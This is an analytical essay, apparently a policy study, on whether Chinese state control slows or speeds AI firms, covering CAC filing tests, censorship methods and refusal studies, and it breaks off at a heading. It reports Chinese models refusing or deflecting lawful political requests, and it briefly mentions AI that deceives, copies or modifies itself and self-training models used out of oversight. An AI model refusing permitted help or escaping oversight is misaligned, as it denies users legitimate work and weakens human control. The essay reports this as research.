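# Chinese party-state control over AI firms: does it slow them down or speed them up?

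## The question, the firms and the agencies

China's leading AI developers are mostly private companies, but their government can license, block, fund and punish them in ways that the US government mostly cannot. The Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs (together, the party-state) decide which chatbots may be released to the public and what those chatbots may say about politics. The party-state also wants the companies to catch up with the United States and end the country's dependence on foreign technology. Its control therefore sometimes delays or narrows the release of a more capable model and sometimes brings one forward.

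Whether party-state control slows Chinese AI firms down or speeds them up matters because developers usually find a model's serious faults only by training and testing it. Regulators learn in much the same way. If safety has to come from trial and repair, it depends on time for correction, meaning the time developers and regulators have to find and fix a model's faults before it or its successor is in use. The question is whether a state that can command its firms leaves more or less of this time than a market does. A government that can halt a launch could add months, but it could also remove them by ordering its firms to overtake a rival.

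The answer also matters outside China. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Thompson (2026) writes that in conversations about AI safety he often hears that America must slow down before it builds something that escapes human control, but that it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. Many of the people who used this argument to defend American strategy to him began by saying they were not China experts. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) describe Chinese views as less settled, with officials pushing back against a slowdown but technologists and policy people sceptical of the idea rather than rejecting it outright, much like the American reaction.

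### The developers and their distance from the frontier

Six companies matter most here. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and publishes its models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, and nobody can recall the copies. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of that July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned, with no conventional business model and a valuation that rests partly on the expectation of state support. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models and keeps some of them closed. ByteDance, which runs the video app Douyin, makes Doubao, and Moonshot makes Kimi. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax makes the popular companion chatbot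 Xingye. The field used to be far wider. Graylin and colleagues recall more than 100 models on the conference floor in 2025 and a small fraction of that number in 2026.

How far these firms trail the frontier (the highest capability any general-purpose model has reached so far) depends a good deal on who is measuring. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag from the day a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on his chosen index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. An earlier Claude had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. On a different index, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model 55 points. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted on the day the model came out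 that this put it behind Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, and ahead of several American flagships.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The US government's testing body, CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind. The choice of test explains part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones, presumably because developers can more easily do well on tests they can see.

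The gap is wider still in hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's previous flagship reached an average of step 17 in a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On a separate set of 41 software vulnerabilities, the American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none.

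Chinese accounts are more optimistic, though less so than their headlines. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, leads with a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap has shrunk to about 3 percent. That figure is a difference in scores and gives little indication of how many months Chinese models lag. Later in the article, Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a government research academy, concedes weaknesses in harder reasoning and tool use.

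The American lead seems to be about three months on broad public tests and quite possibly eight or more on demanding work. These figures all compare released models, and as Raschka points out, the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. With a three-month lead, an American developer could spend roughly that long on repairs before a Chinese model drew level, assuming the Chinese firms kept up their present pace without the American developer's continued progress. They might not. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, while analysts also pointed to other explanations, including efficiency. To the extent that the agencies are right, the Chinese firms would also slow down if the American developer did.

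### The agencies

No single ministry runs AI policy, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) comes closest. It began as a regulator of online content and moved into cybersecurity, data and algorithms, as Singer and Sheehan (2025) detail in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment. The CAC assesses and lists public generative-AI services before launch, a procedure called filing. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, produces technical documents that turn the CAC's broad rules into criteria a company can test against. Singer and Sheehan consider those documents burdensome but credit them with showing developers a clearer route to compliance.

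The economic agencies have different powers. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, handles industrial policy and reviews investments. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) administers export controls, so it would probably handle a ban on sending a Chinese model abroad. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, usually called "the industry ministry", oversees telecom networks and manufacturing, including the chip industry. The science ministry led AI policy in 2017 but has since lost influence.

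The relative influence of these bodies shifts, and outsiders infer it from small signs. When the government issued its generative-AI rules in July 2023, the NDRC signed second, after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies. Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as a partial measure of influence, and see this order as evidence that growth had become a higher priority relative to control. They do not name a leading agency for the period since early 2025.

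People close to the regulators told Graylin and colleagues that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, so the CAC's reach is not evidence that anyone in Beijing is monitoring AI for dangerous capabilities. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can no longer correct or stop it, was largely absent from the labs' priorities, though some safety institutions had begun to pay attention to it.

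### What it takes to hold a model back

To restrain an AI developer, a government needs the authority to stop the firm, information about what it is building, and the will to act. Any two without the third achieve very little. For example, a regulator with full legal powers that doesn't know what a firm is building will stop the wrong things or nothing.

Self-driving cars show what can happen when the state has the power, the information and the will to intervene. Chinese carmakers expected approval for certain autonomous systems in 2025 and had started preparing for mass production. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, reports that regulators slowed the approvals after a Xiaomi car in assisted-driving mode crashed that March and killed three university students. The state already had the licensing power, and the crash gave regulators clear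 evidence of the danger and, apparently, the will to act. A dangerous flaw in a language model may not produce such visible evidence.

Restraint can also bite at different points in a model's life, and a government may be strong at one and helpless at another:

- **Training.** A stop here keeps the capability from existing at all, but the regulator has to know about the run.
- **Internal use.** The company's own staff and software agents put the model to work, possibly on building its successor, whether or not the public ever sees it.
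- **Domestic launch.** The model opens to users in China. Filing sits here.
- **Release of weights.** Copies spread beyond anyone's reach, at home and abroad.
- **Withdrawal.** The company or the state takes a faulty model out of service. This works for a chatbot on the company's own servers and fails for weights that strangers have already downloaded.

Internal use of models deserves more attention than it gets. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Such a model could do most of its consequential work before anyone applied for permission to launch it.

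Will is the hardest of the conditions to judge from outside. In November 2026 the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, but as jacquesthibs notes, the article does not call for slowing down. Xi Jinping told officials in January 2026 that AI must not "spiral out of control". Controllability (*kekong*), a recurring goal in Chinese AI policy, is also ambiguous, since it can refer to political control, cybersecurity, domestic technology or human control over machines.

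### Four eras of policy

The will to restrain has also come and gone. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four eras.

From 2017 to early 2020, the government wrote few rules for AI and spent freely on it. China's leaders thought they were behind and wanted to move fast, and the CAC played a marginal role. The 2017 national AI plan set a goal of leading the world by 2030, and provinces competed to host AI companies. Chinese startups' share of global AI equity funding rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017.

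By 2020 Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the party believed the country had largely caught up. A crackdown followed and lasted until late 2022. Regulators stopped the share sale of the payments firm Ant, investigated the ride-hailing firm Didi, and wrote the first rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021, which made the harm from the crackdown look bearable.

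The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that confidence. Washington had restricted sales of advanced chips to China a month earlier, China's economy grew only 3.1 percent that year, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent the following June. Even so, the CAC's first draft rules, in April 2023, were strict. They required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which no developer could do. Scholars published objections, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version, in July, applied the information controls only to model output that the general public could access, in effect restricting domestic launches instead of training. The Star estimates that the original rule would have delayed Chinese companies by months.

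The current period began in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that worked through problems at length before answering. DeepSeek's V3 model had already matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December on SemiAnalysis's composite score, but R1 still surprised people in China and the United States, apparently including China's own leaders. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China went from two or three years behind to two or three months. Raschka's method gives a longer lag of 130 days for R1 at release, which is also longer than Kimi's today, although the 17-benchmark comparison finds that the gap was narrowest around R1. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* offers a possible explanation for the reaction, which is that DeepSeek switched to reasoning models extremely quickly and released one before many American companies did.

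Beijing believed it, which was what mattered for policy. Leaders invited AI founders to high-level party meetings, and local governments and state-owned companies rushed to install DeepSeek's models despite heavy debts. The authorities also tightened control by issuing new rules on labelling AI-generated content and, reportedly, by screening DeepSeek's investors and limiting its staff's travel.

From this history, Singer and Sheehan infer a cycle in which control tightens when China's leaders feel technologically strong and the economy can withstand it, and loosens when technology or growth lags. Since R1, China has had impressive models but a weak economy, so the two factors have pushed policy in opposite directions. Venture funding for Chinese AI startups fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025. Singer and Sheehan say this is the first such split since 2017 and see it as a test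 that makes Beijing harder to predict.

The inference is plausible, but it rests on very few cases, and some of them fit loosely. Growth was about 6.5 percent in the first era while leaders felt behind, so growth and confidence seem to have diverged earlier too. The crackdown began in 2020, when growth had dropped to 2.3 percent. The government already knew it was losing when it issued the strict draft of 2023, and the draft was softened at least partly because of lobbying. The argument is also circular if the main evidence that Beijing felt confident is that it cracked down. A proper test needs signs of confidence from before the policy, such as leaders' speeches or the model rankings they were reading.

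Sustained loosening while Chinese models were visibly catching up with the frontier would count against the cycle, as would sustained tightening after they had fallen back. If restrictions kept following particular scares, as the driving rules followed the Xiaomi crash, that would suggest confidence was never the main driver. The December 2025 draft rules on humanlike chatbots, which would again require companies to train only on government-approved material, fit the theory's account of technological strength but fit poorly with its account of growth. Jobs may be harder for the theory to explain. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, describes fears of mass displacement that have risen sharply over two years and now seem to extend to senior officials. If Beijing restrained AI to protect employment in a year of poor growth, it would be tightening out of weakness, the opposite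 of what the cycle predicts.

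## How a model gets permission to launch in China

The CAC has the most power over AI firms at launch, because of the filing requirement. It tests the model and can keep it off the market until its answers are acceptable, even though filing (*bei'an*) formally means little more than putting information on record. Filing is probably the closest thing China has to a general pre-release check on AI, so what the officials test for matters a lot.

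### From register to licence

The procedure began with recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts and videos a user sees. From March 2022, providers whose algorithms could shape public opinion or mobilise people had to register them with the CAC within ten working days of starting the service. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, studied the Chinese documents and interviewed lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024. Bit Wise points out that setting the deadline after launch suggests the CAC wanted to be notified and did not plan to grant permission.

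The public learned almost nothing from the early entries. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) examined the first thirty, which the CAC published that August. Weibo, a microblogging platform, said it ranked trending searches by adding together search, discussion and sharing popularity and multiplying the total by an interaction rate, a method outsiders could have guessed. The register's user manual showed that companies submit much more privately, including the name and source of each training dataset and a security self-assessment, though apparently not their code. Sheehan and Du also wondered whether the CAC had the expertise to understand these files, citing a report of a meeting where ByteDance employees resorted to metaphors and simplified language.

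Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning deepfakes and other synthetic media, extended the register in January 2023. The Interim Measures for generative AI followed on 15 August. Article 2 limits the Measures to services for the public in mainland China, exempting companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Its wording is nearly the same as in the 2022 rules, so the text alone suggests the same notification process.

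CAC officials added a large-model filing alongside the older algorithm filing, creating what Chinese lawyers call a dual filing system. The algorithm filing remains in place but is largely a formality, according to Bit Wise's sources. For the large-model filing, the authorities test the model repeatedly. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) note in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* that the rounds of consultation and testing have no explicit basis in law. One lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

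Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) cited lawyers who had observed that many firms only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan had concluded that officials treated registration as a licence, because they withheld acceptance until the model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews mostly support Sheehan. Zhang's introduction also calls the pre-launch assessment a "licensing requirement", the only one of its kind in the world at the time. If officials can withhold a filing number, and launching without one is illegal, then the number is a licence even if the Measures call it something else.

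Since February 2024 British central government departments have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools in a register. Nobody reviews the records, and a department can still use a tool that has no entry. In 2022 the police in Hampshire and Thames Valley listed a tool for grading the risk of domestic abuse and promised an impact assessment before deployment. Pi and colleagues found that by 2025 the entry still had no assessment, and they learned only from other sources that the project was on hold. The comparison with China is imperfect, because the British register covers the state's own tools and the Chinese one covers companies' products, but it does show what Chinese officials gain by reviewing entries and attaching consequences to them. Chinese officials also publish far less than British ones. The CAC releases its lists as Word documents with a name, a category and a purpose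 for each entry, so outsiders can't tell how carefully anyone checked the technical file behind it.

### The steps

A typical large-model filing goes roughly like this:

1. The company tests its own model against the national standard, either in-house or through an outside agency, and writes a security self-assessment. Under the 2024 rules, the firm's legal representative signs an in-house report together with the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance.
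2. It sends the report to the provincial CAC office with its user agreement, its rules for data annotators, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. It also opens test accounts, so that officials can try the model before the public does. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC outsources this testing, but not to whom. If the testers object to the answers, the company fine-tunes the model and tries again.
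4. The case moves to the central CAC in Beijing, which completes the filing.
5. The CAC publishes the new entries in batches. The company then has to display the model's name and filing number prominently in its product, and app stores check for a number before they list an app.

Parts of this account are uncertain. Bit Wise's sources disagreed on whether companies start the large-model filing themselves or wait for the CAC to ask. Some said the provincial offices run their own tests, while others said the offices only forward documents. The practice may vary by province. Several sources said the procedure had changed within months.

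Later accounts conflict too. In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) of the Chinese law firm Fangda Partners write that where a company files depends on the component. If a product combines a generative model with search and ranking algorithms, the company files the model with the province and the two algorithms with the central CAC. According to Bit Wise, a generative model typically goes through both filings. The algorithm register fits Bit Wise's account better. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries there in November 2025, and nearly 88 percent were for generative AI.

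Applications that call an already filed model over the internet go through a lighter process called registration, which local CAC offices handle alone. A small company can therefore build a product on Qwen or DeepSeek without going through the full examination. It does not have this option with a foreign model, because the 2024 rules require any service built on another firm's model to use one that its developer has filed.

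### The exam in numbers

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) (GB/T 45654-2025) has set the test since November 2025. It builds on TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) (TC260-003). The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for large-model filing.

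Both documents list 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert the state, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to sensitive uses such as medicine and finance.

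The company writes its own bank of test questions, updates it at least monthly and draws a random sample from it. The minimum figures have not changed since 2024:

| What the company tests | Questions in the bank | Questions in the sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Whether the model refuses what it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
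| Whether it answers what it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

In 2024 a company had to run the 1,000-question test three times, using human reviewers, keywords and a classifier (a second model that labels answers acceptable or unacceptable). The 2025 standard specifies two runs, one with human reviewers and one with automated tools.

A developer can't pass by making the model decline everything sensitive, because the question bank used to test the limit on refusals has to cover China's political system, history, beliefs and "heroic martyrs", among other things. The model has to give acceptable answers, and the burden this puts on developers comes more from censorship than from testing.

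A developer must reject any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the material is "illegal and unhealthy". Human reviewers then check at least 4,000 items from the training data, and 96 percent of them must be clean. Automated tools check at least a tenth of the data, and 98 percent of that must be clean.

Suppose a company draws 1,000 questions at random from a bank of 2,000. The model passes if no more than 100 of its answers are bad, and the standard sets no separate pass mark for any single risk. The bank needs only 50 questions on subverting the state, so the sample would contain about 25 of them. A model that gave a bad answer to every one of these and did well on everything else would score 97.5 percent. The refusal test is stricter, with 15 mistakes allowed in 300 questions, but a bank with the minimum 20 questions on subversion would put only about 12 in the sample,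 so on paper this model would usually pass that test too. The company also has some freedom to choose easy questions, because the minimums for the 31 risks add up to 1,130 and the other 870 questions can cover whichever of the risks it likes.

In practice, a model like that would almost certainly not get through. The authorities run their own tests with questions nobody outside knows, and everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content control to come first. The published numbers are better understood as a minimum that companies meet before those tests begin.

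A pass rate is a reasonable measure of offensive content, because each bad answer does a little harm and halving the number of bad answers roughly halves the harm. It is a poor measure of risks where one failure could be a catastrophe. If a model gives usable help with a biological weapon in one out of every 10,000 attempts, the test would miss the fault about nine times in ten, even if all 1,000 questions were such attempts (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90). If the fault did turn up, it would count as one of the 100 permitted failures, the same as a slur about someone's home province.

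If a model answers 1,000 test questions with no failures, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that its true failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a service that answers ten million similar questions a day could fail 30,000 times. A longer test with no failures would lower that limit, but it would still cover only what the model writes in reply to a prompt, and loss of control concerns what a model does when it has tools and works through many steps.

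TC260's 2024 document tells providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in malware and in biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no tests for these risks. The 2025 standard drops the chapter containing this warning, although the same approval process could in principle include tests for catastrophic risks.

### How many services pass, and how long they wait

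The number of completed filings has grown quickly. Cui (2025), in China Daily, gives totals for the early period, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the count for the end of 2025. This year's totals come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the CAC.

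| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The Cyberspace Administration of China completed 48 filings in January and February 2026 and, by Digital Policy Alert's count, 72 in the next two months. Its latest notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports 133 for September and October. The filing process has not kept the number of Chinese AI services small. Registrations are growing faster than filings, with 224 in September and October, so more products seem to be taking this lighter route.

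How long one case takes is much harder to establish. The public lists don't give application dates, and the CAC does not publish how many companies are waiting or have given up. Bit Wise was told that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again, but that some firms may repeat this process for a long time. The lawyers Zhang quotes also expected the assessment to take considerable time. The first 64 services, which were the fastest cases, waited at most about four and a half months if they all applied after the Measures took effect in mid-August 2023.

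Waits were probably a problem in 2024. A lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the full procedure for riskier models. That August, the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline large-model filing and lower its costs for companies. The CAC now clears more than four times as many services a month as it did in late 2023. This could mean that waits are shorter or that more companies are applying.

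The number of unfiled models doesn't show how many regulators have rejected. In May 2024 the Chinese tech outlet 36kr counted 305 models and found that only about 45 percent had completed filing. But research institutes had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to launch them. A report described by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) puts the number of large models released in China by the end of 2025 at more than 1,500, about twice the 748 filed services. That comparison is even weaker evidence of rejections, because one service can run on several models and a developer can release a model without offering a public service.

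A long wait need not slow a developer's research, because the company can train its next model while officials test the current one. It can also prepare early. DeepSeek first appeared in the algorithm register in June 2024, seven months before the launch that made it famous. A three-month wait would matter commercially, since the American lead on broad public tests is about that long, but it would delay only Chinese users' access to the model.

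### What never reaches the gate

The filing system controls which AI services can launch to the Chinese public and, because the CAC can take services down, which stay available. It does not cover anything before launch. Under the exemption in Article 2, a company can train a model of any size and use it internally without filing, and that would include Zhipu's planned self-training model.

Services for foreigners are exempt for the same reason. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch overseas first while they wait for a result at home. Products for business customers face much lower hurdles than consumer apps, though industry insiders said that officials interpret "public-facing" broadly and sometimes include these products.

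Updates are a bigger gap than either, because developers release new versions all the time. A provider must report changes to its filed information within ten working days. After an important update, however, the Standardization Administration of China standard calls for only another in-house assessment. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) recorded a change to just one existing filing in September and October 2026, when its list had more than 1,100 services. Pi and colleagues found only two entries for DeepSeek in the algorithm register. Once a service has its number, the company can apparently replace the model behind it several times without another state examination. Bit Wise describes continuing contact between the CAC and providers after launch, much like its supervision of social media, so officials may still hear about major changes, though informally and probably because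 of a complaint about content.

Enforcement is selective too. According to Yin and colleagues, the CAC may take down public services that skipped the filing, particularly those with many users or illegal output. A small unfiled service that avoids illegal output may well go unnoticed. The founder of Alien Chat, a companion app, faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content that its AI generated. Companion services that reach thresholds such as one million registered users now need a security assessment.

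### Is the gate strict or lenient?

On one view, this process is a working pre-release check. Officials get access to a model before the public does, can block its release, and have made developers retrain models until the officials were satisfied. Few governments have such routine access to unreleased products. The process also gives developers some time to make corrections, although they use it to fix political and other offensive content.

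Zhang thinks the state is being deliberately lenient with its AI companies. She argues that the government has little desire for strict rules because it not only makes AI policy but also invests in AI firms, supplies them with data and buys their products. American chip controls and the slump of 2023 made it even less willing to impose such rules. In her view, the harms of AI had not yet become serious threats to political stability. She therefore reads the Interim Measures mainly as a signal to investors, officials and companies that the state wanted the industry to grow.

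Her best evidence is the revision of the Measures between April and July 2023. According to Abiri (2025) in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the final text eased the rules in two substantive ways, by dropping a blanket requirement for licences before launch and the unworkable demand for truth and accuracy. Limiting the rules to public services probably mattered more than either change, because it spared research and internal use. Reuters called the final rules "far less onerous" and quoted the regulator as wanting to support the technology. Abiri cautions that evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial, since outsiders see the successive drafts but not the discussions between them.

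The drafters still kept the filing, the security assessment and the duty to uphold core socialist values. CAC officials then rebuilt much of the discarded licensing through the large-model filing, which was still taking shape when Zhang wrote. If Beijing had only wanted to be lenient, it could have left Article 17 as the notification requirement it appears to be.

The standard itself gives Zhang more support. Its pass marks stayed the same between February 2024 and April 2025, while the models improved a great deal. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the 2025 version, so they had a hand in setting the requirements for their own models. This does not prove favouritism, because regulators everywhere rely on companies for technical knowledge. Overall, the evidence fits an approval process that is strict about political speech and undemanding about almost everything else.

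Zhang also suggests that leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over European and American ones. This is hard to believe for American firms because, by her own account, no other country required permission, so an American developer could launch its model as soon as it was ready.

Zhang's warning about safety is more persuasive. She argues that light rules could leave regulators lagging behind the technology until accidents or even disasters occur. *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang*, a summary from the University of Cologne, says that when a state mobilises all of society behind AI, its leaders may learn of the harm too late to reverse it. The large-model filing does little to address this, because the officials who meet developers most often are checking for offensive answers. However, officials now seem to worry about job losses, which Zhang listed among the harms that did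 not yet threaten stability, so one of her premises may be changing.

A stronger argument that requiring permission helps Chinese firms is that it keeps competitors out. Zhang recounts that by February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. Apple later removed about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store after being ordered to do so. Yin and colleagues report that the CAC still reviews products more cautiously when they depend on foreign infrastructure. Filing may delay each new service from a Chinese developer by weeks or months, but once the service is out, it does not have to compete with ChatGPT for users at home.

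## Regime stability: the cost of censorship and the market for surveillance

The party-state cares about AI partly because it fears unrest. A chatbot can give people information that censors have spent years removing from the Chinese internet, and help them write a petition, so developers have to censor it before launch. The censoring takes time and sometimes makes the product worse. But the fear of unrest also makes the police big customers for AI, and some Chinese firms have got contracts and data from them that private customers could hardly have offered.

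### Where censorship enters a model

Developers can censor a model by cleaning its training data, fine-tuning the model, or adding filters to the running service. The national standard calls for measures both before and after launch. ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* lists filtering the training data and monitoring both what users type and what the model answers.

Cleaning the data is laborious. Companies remove problematic information and keep databases of thousands of sensitive keywords, which they have to update weekly, according to The Decoder's summary of a 2024 Financial Times report. Engineers told the newspaper that the work was complicated because Chinese models still learned mostly from English text. Regulators sometimes intervene in data collection too. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote the CAC's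 account of a 2025 campaign during which the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable sources and wrote strict rules for its web crawlers.

Some political slant gets into models without deliberate filtering, so it adds nothing to Chinese developers' costs. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in Nature, reports that an open-weight model answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably after extra training on Chinese state-coordinated media. American models have a similar slant. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English.

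Fine-tuning, a later round of training on examples of good answers, can teach a model to refuse a question or to answer it in official terms. It changes the model's weights, so the censorship remains when someone downloads the model and runs it elsewhere. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites tests in which DeepSeek's R1 censored political questions across languages, and in which models trained to imitate R1 learned to do the same. Testers for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line.

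Filters are separate programs that block a prompt or an answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's online service by asking it to comment on 646 sensitive topics. For some of them, the service returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". Pan and Xu also saw services shut down whole conversations and delete them. A filter is probably the easiest of these methods to change, because a company can add a keyword without retraining a model.

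There seem to be no public figures for what any firm spends on censorship compliance. The best evidence of delay is an account by an anonymous employee of an AI company in Hangzhou, which Marketing-Interactive repeats from the Financial Times. The employee said the company's model failed the official test for unknown reasons and passed only after months of "guessing and adjusting". The account covers one company in 2024, when the procedure was new.

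Compliance has probably become cheaper since then. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell AI censorship platforms to smaller companies. The rules therefore create a cost for startups and a line of business for the largest firms. Ryan and colleagues also inferred from more than 100 job advertisements for content censors that companies still need people for political and cultural judgement.

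### How often Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the questions from events the government had censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages the government had blocked individually. The four Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025. The five American models were two versions of Meta's Llama 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They asked each model every question 100 times, in separate conversations.

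BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even when refusals were excluded.

Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. But the Chinese models BaiChuan and ChatGLM were both at 8.3 percent, within the American range, so the evidence on errors is weaker than the evidence on refusals.

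Besides censorship, different training data or weaker models could explain these gaps. If Chinese-language data were the main cause, each model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English, but language made a much smaller difference than country of origin. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which is hard to explain if the Chinese models were just worse. ChatGLM, the only one of the four Chinese models released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused the least.

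This pattern is consistent with censorship under government pressure, although Pan and Xu say clearly that they have not shown that the rules caused it. ChatGLM may have been more open because of its academic origins, but it is only one model. Three of the four Chinese models are now very old, and Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to the models people use today. They also used the programming interface, and consumer apps may behave differently.

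Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer Chinese models: Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government. When asked in English, these models refused 86 percent of the requests set in China, 24 percent of the same requests set in a foreign democracy, and 29 percent of those set in invented places. Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused the same request for Chinese cities.

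The task was the same each time, so general caution can't explain the difference. But Chinese regulation may not explain all of it. American models refused 23 percent of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign democracy, perhaps because organising in China can be dangerous for the person asking.

The Chinese models also refused to help people organise more often than they refused to help them complain. They refused 54 percent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, but only 42 percent of requests to criticise it without mobilising anyone. Political scientists have found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors tolerate much criticism but suppress posts that could bring people together. The models still refused many requests for criticism, and Liu and colleagues suggest that firms block more than they need to because a forbidden answer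 creates a legal risk for them, while an unnecessary refusal does them much less harm.

The study's wider comparison is less convincing. It tested whether the Chinese models' extra strictness was specific to politics or extended to harmful requests in general. The extra strictness appeared greater for political requests, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24) and disappeared when GPT-4o and Gemini were excluded.

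Refusals are becoming a poorer measure of censorship. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about a foreign country fell from 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because the models deflected more, for example by sending users to official channels. Deflections made up 23 percent of political answers in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English.

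*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports a similar change over time in Alibaba's models. Outright refusals rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then fell to zero in Qwen3.5, while the models' answers moved steadily closer to the official line. The filing test's limit on refusals may have encouraged this, because a model that answers in official language can stay under the limit without saying anything forbidden. The drop in refusals is therefore not evidence that censorship has loosened.

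### Does censorship make models less capable?

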